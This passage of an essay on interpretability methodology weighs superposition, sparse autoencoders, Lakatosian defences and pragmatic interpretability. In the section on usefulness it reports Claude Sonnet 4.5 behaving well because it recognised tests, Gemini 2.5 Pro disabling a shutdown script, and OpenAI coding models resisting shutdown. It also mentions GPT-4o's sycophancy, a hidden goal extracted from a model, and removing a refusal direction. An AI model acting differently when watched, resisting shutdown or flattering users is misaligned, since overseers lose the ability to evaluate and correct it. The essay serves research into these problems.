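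The essay's general claims are harder to test. The essay proposes that features are the fundamental units of networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative and meant them both as empirical claims and as advice on how to think about networks. This makes them difficult to refute, because someone who gives up the empirical part can keep the advice.

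The essay cites the biologist Theodor Schwann to defend making bold claims. In 1839 Schwann claimed that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that it is both a separate entity and a building block, and that cells form much as crystals do. The last claim was badly wrong. Biologists abandoned it but kept the word "cell" and the other two claims.

Both sides can use this history. The vocabulary was useful before anyone knew where cells came from, but Schwann's theory of their origin was definite enough to refute. Olah and colleagues made one similarly definite suggestion. They had found neurons in several image models that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, which helps to locate the edges of objects. They suggested that if this finding led biologists to discover such neurons in brains, it would be very strong evidence that different networks learn the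 same features.

The comparison with cells is with a vocabulary that succeeded. Nineteenth-century phrenologists named dozens of mental faculties, assigned each one a place on the skull, and could describe anyone in these terms, but their vocabulary failed. So even a vocabulary that makes no predictions needs some test.

One such test is whether people who use the words independently get the same answers. Olah and Jermyn (2024) point out in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that the discovery of cells eventually allowed doctors to count white blood cells. Two laboratories that count the cells in the same blood sample should get about the same number. Researchers can't yet count features this consistently, because SAEs with different sizes or random seeds give different lists of features.

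### When a pattern is evidence

Olah and Jermyn think that measuring too early can mislead a new field. A paper may measure a quantity carefully without establishing that it tracks the property of interest. Their own team once tried a new way of training SAEs that looked promising in summary statistics. They realised that the statistics were misleading only when they inspected the latents.

They also argue that testing hypotheses against each other works best when researchers already have the right ones. A nineteenth-century physicist could have compared every known explanation of the Sun's energy and still missed the right one, because nobody knew about nuclear reactions.

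Olah and Jermyn propose looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern too intricate to come from chance or from the measuring instrument, instead of using a statistical test. For example, the cells that Robert Hooke drew in the seventeenth century would have been convincing even if he had looked at hundreds of dull samples first. Olah and Jermyn do not trust saliency maps in the same way, because the detail in these maps may come from the image instead of the network.

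GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, ignoring rotations and reflections, so this order is unlikely to be an accident. The pattern gave researchers something to explain, but they needed predictions to choose between explanations, several of which failed the later experiments described above.

Evidence of structure also has to be much stronger than an impression that some sentences have something in common, because people had that impression about most random directions in BERT, as noted earlier.

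### Searching for something and testing a theory

Psychologists faced a related problem when many of their published findings failed to replicate. One diagnosis was that the link between their theories and their experiments was too weak. In theory-testing research, the theory implies a particular result, whereas in discovery-oriented research it suggests where to look without implying that any particular search will succeed. For example, failing to find a planet around one star is not evidence against the theory that other stars have planets. Similarly, superposition suggests that a model might have a latent for sarcasm but does not imply it, so a failed search is only weak evidence against the theory.

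Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that superposition is true of a model. In a discovery-oriented search, they expect to find a latent for 10% of the concepts they try if superposition is true, and for 2% if it is false. In a theory-testing experiment, they are certain to get the predicted result if superposition is true, and have a 20% chance of getting it if superposition is false. The table shows the probability they should assign to superposition after one result.

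| | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery-oriented search | 83% | 48% |
| Theory-testing experiment | 83% | 0% |

A success is equally persuasive whether it comes from a search or a test, so a paper that reports only a success can make a search look like a test. The difference between them appears when the result is negative.

Failed searches do accumulate as evidence, however. If 20 independent searches in a row fail, the probability falls to about 15%. Researchers can therefore excuse a single failure but not the whole record, provided that they publish the failures and say roughly how often they expect to succeed, since superposition alone does not imply a success rate.

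Searches also need stricter checks than tests do. Suppose a model has latents for 6 of 100 concepts, and an experiment detects 80% of the real ones but gives a false alarm for 5% of the rest. About half of the roughly ten reported discoveries will be false. Before anyone builds on a newly discovered latent, it should pass a second experiment on new text.

### Defending superposition as a core assumption

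If failed searches do not count against superposition, its supporters need another reason to keep it. They can cite Lakatos's view that scientists may protect the core of a theory. The core here is the claim that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which does not by itself imply any particular measurement result.

Newton's law of gravity also needs added assumptions, because astronomers can't use it to predict a planet's path without listing the other bodies that pull on the planet. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, astronomers kept the law and proposed another planet. They calculated where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed a planet called Vulcan but never found it. Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained Mercury's path without another planet.

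Lewis Smith, who questioned whether all of a network's features are directions, agreed in a comment on *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that the linear representation hypothesis is difficult to test in isolation. Smith wanted researchers to give such tests higher priority. On the Lakatosian view, researchers can instead judge the hypothesis by the theories built on it. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* similarly judges an idea by whether it explains many things and helps further work, and concludes that superposition and linear representation both fall short in some way.

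This defence works only if the amended theories predict something new and some of those predictions come true. When an SAE leaves part of a model's activations unexplained, blaming features it has not yet learned is like proposing an unseen planet to explain an irregular orbit, which worked for Neptune but not for Vulcan. The explanation becomes informative once someone calculates how much of the unexplained part a larger SAE should account for, and then trains one to check.

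The successful predictions must also depend on the core idea, superposition. Liu and colleagues' derivation of how loss falls with width does, because it starts from overlapping directions. The theory that derives the circle of months from word counts doesn't use superposition, so its success doesn't count in favor of the idea.

Lakatos's standard has no deadline. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades, and supporters of superposition could likewise keep asking for more time. They would be easier to hold to account if they said which result they expect next and which assumption they would give up if they didn't get it.

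### Do sparse autoencoders count as a success?

Supporters can point to the use of SAEs as a product of the superposition hypothesis. Smith says the toy model of Elhage and colleagues inspired the papers on SAEs. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) explains the link. If activations are weighted sums of sparse features in fewer dimensions than there are features, sparse coding can recover the features in some order. This follows from compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from a small number of measurements. Superposition prompted a new use for SAEs, but they already existed, since Lee, Liu and colleagues cite lecture notes on them from 2011.

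A false theory can still lead to a useful tool. Many Victorians believed that foul air spread cholera, so they supported new sewers to remove the smell. The sewers reduced cholera by keeping waste out of the drinking water. SAEs might likewise be useful because people find sparse descriptions easy to read, whether or not the network has more features than dimensions.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have had mixed results. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on them, as they describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They had predicted that classifiers based on a few latents would be more reliable on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget information. But they helped researchers discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and helped them extract a goal that others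 had hidden in a model. Nanda and colleagues concluded that SAEs are good at finding the unexpected, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better with a dataset built for the purpose.

The failed prediction about classifiers is only weak evidence against superposition, because the prediction also assumed that interpretable features would be more reliable on new data. Finding a hidden goal is also only weak evidence for superposition, because an SAE could find one in a layer with fewer features than dimensions. SAEs therefore count as a success for the vocabulary, which led researchers to a tool for discovery. To support the theory, researchers need results that depend on how many features there are and how much their directions overlap.

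### Judging research by its usefulness

Nanda's team responded to this record by dropping complete reverse engineering of networks as its main goal. It now starts from a problem in AI safety and chooses a "proxy task", which uses current models to give objective feedback on progress.

Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The team considers it possible but unlikely that the vector itself encouraged misbehaviour. SAEs did no better than this simple method, as Nanda (2025) also emphasised in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The method needed only one useful direction, so it would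 have worked even if many other features were not directions.

This approach leaves room for predictions. When a project aims to understand something, Nanda and colleagues allow the proxy task to be a falsifiable prediction about what an intervention will do. For example, they investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish its assigned problems and allow the shutdown. If confusion was the cause, a clearer instruction should stop the behavior. When the team specified that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. The prediction could have failed, and it required no theory of how networks represent features. Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted, so the explanation may not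 apply to every model.

Critics worry that demanding quick results will discourage important discoveries. One commenter pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen how their theories would change the world. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability methods must compete on task scores with simpler methods that do not have to explain anything, so the work that produces understanding may not survive. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should do open-ended research. They suggest that most should explore for a limited time, often about two weeks, and then look for a task that could show whether their insight is real. They also list superposition among the topics that have stayed relevant for years and across different kinds of model.

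Usefulness alone is a poor guide to when a method will stop working. A steering vector may pass every test for reasons nobody understands, then fail on the next model. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues similarly for theory, comparing AI developers who work without it to structural engineers who work without models of wind. Potts concedes that interpretability has so far done little for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing its training and instructions, with no publicly known help from circuit analysis.

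### Networks may be too complex for compact theories

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that the theories researchers want exist. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but people can only work with short explanations. A one-kilobyte explanation of a one-terabyte model would be a billion times smaller than the model. They argue that if a paragraph could explain everything the model does, a much smaller model could probably have done the same job. A shorter explanation would also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

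This is a strong objection to a short and complete explanation of a model. It is weaker against predictive theories, which don't need to reproduce the whole system. Halving the volume of a gas at a constant temperature doubles its pressure, and we can predict this without following the molecules. A law relating a model's loss to its width similarly leaves out the individual weights. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend looking for general rules at a higher level, as meteorologists do, so their position is compatible with demanding predictions.

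They favour representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. A reader of their article replied that this method also assumes models encode concepts linearly. Researchers who use it therefore also have reason to test the linear representation hypothesis.

The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because a theory that correctly describes a model's behaviour on 99.9% of a billion requests is still wrong about a million of them. A theory would be safer to use if it specified where it stops applying, but current claims about features rarely do.

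Potts replies that networks should be easier to understand than organisms, because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it does not show that compact theories exist. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a series of disappointing methods, including saliency maps and SAEs. Those failures could mean that networks are too complex or that the methods were bad. Supporters of the complexity view could also make a falsifiable prediction, for example that explanations of a fixed length will account for a shrinking share of behaviour as models grow.

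### Stating which kind of claim it is

These researchers disagree about what the field should do next, but all their positions give authors a reason to state what kind of claim they are making. Leavitt and Morcos welcome intuition as a source of hypotheses and object only when researchers leave it untested. Olah and Jermyn want qualitative discoveries to count as results in their own right. Nanda and colleagues distinguish showing that a method works from learning something about a model. Potts recommends judging each interpretability claim separately.

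Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that is connected with refusing harmful requests. They could make four different claims about it.

| Kind of claim | Example | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "We call this the refusal direction" | Do other researchers apply the term to the same thing? |
| Discovery | "Removing this direction stopped the model from refusing our English requests" | Does the result hold when others repeat the experiment? |
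| Prediction | "Removing it will also stop refusals in Korean, without affecting ordinary answers" | Does this happen in an experiment nobody has run yet? |
| Usefulness | "Monitoring it detects harmful requests better than a simple classifier does" | Does it win a fair comparison? |

If removing the refusal direction has no effect in Korean, the prediction is false, but the discovery about English still holds. Researchers who had written only that the model "represents refusal as a direction" could claim afterwards that they never meant to include Korean.
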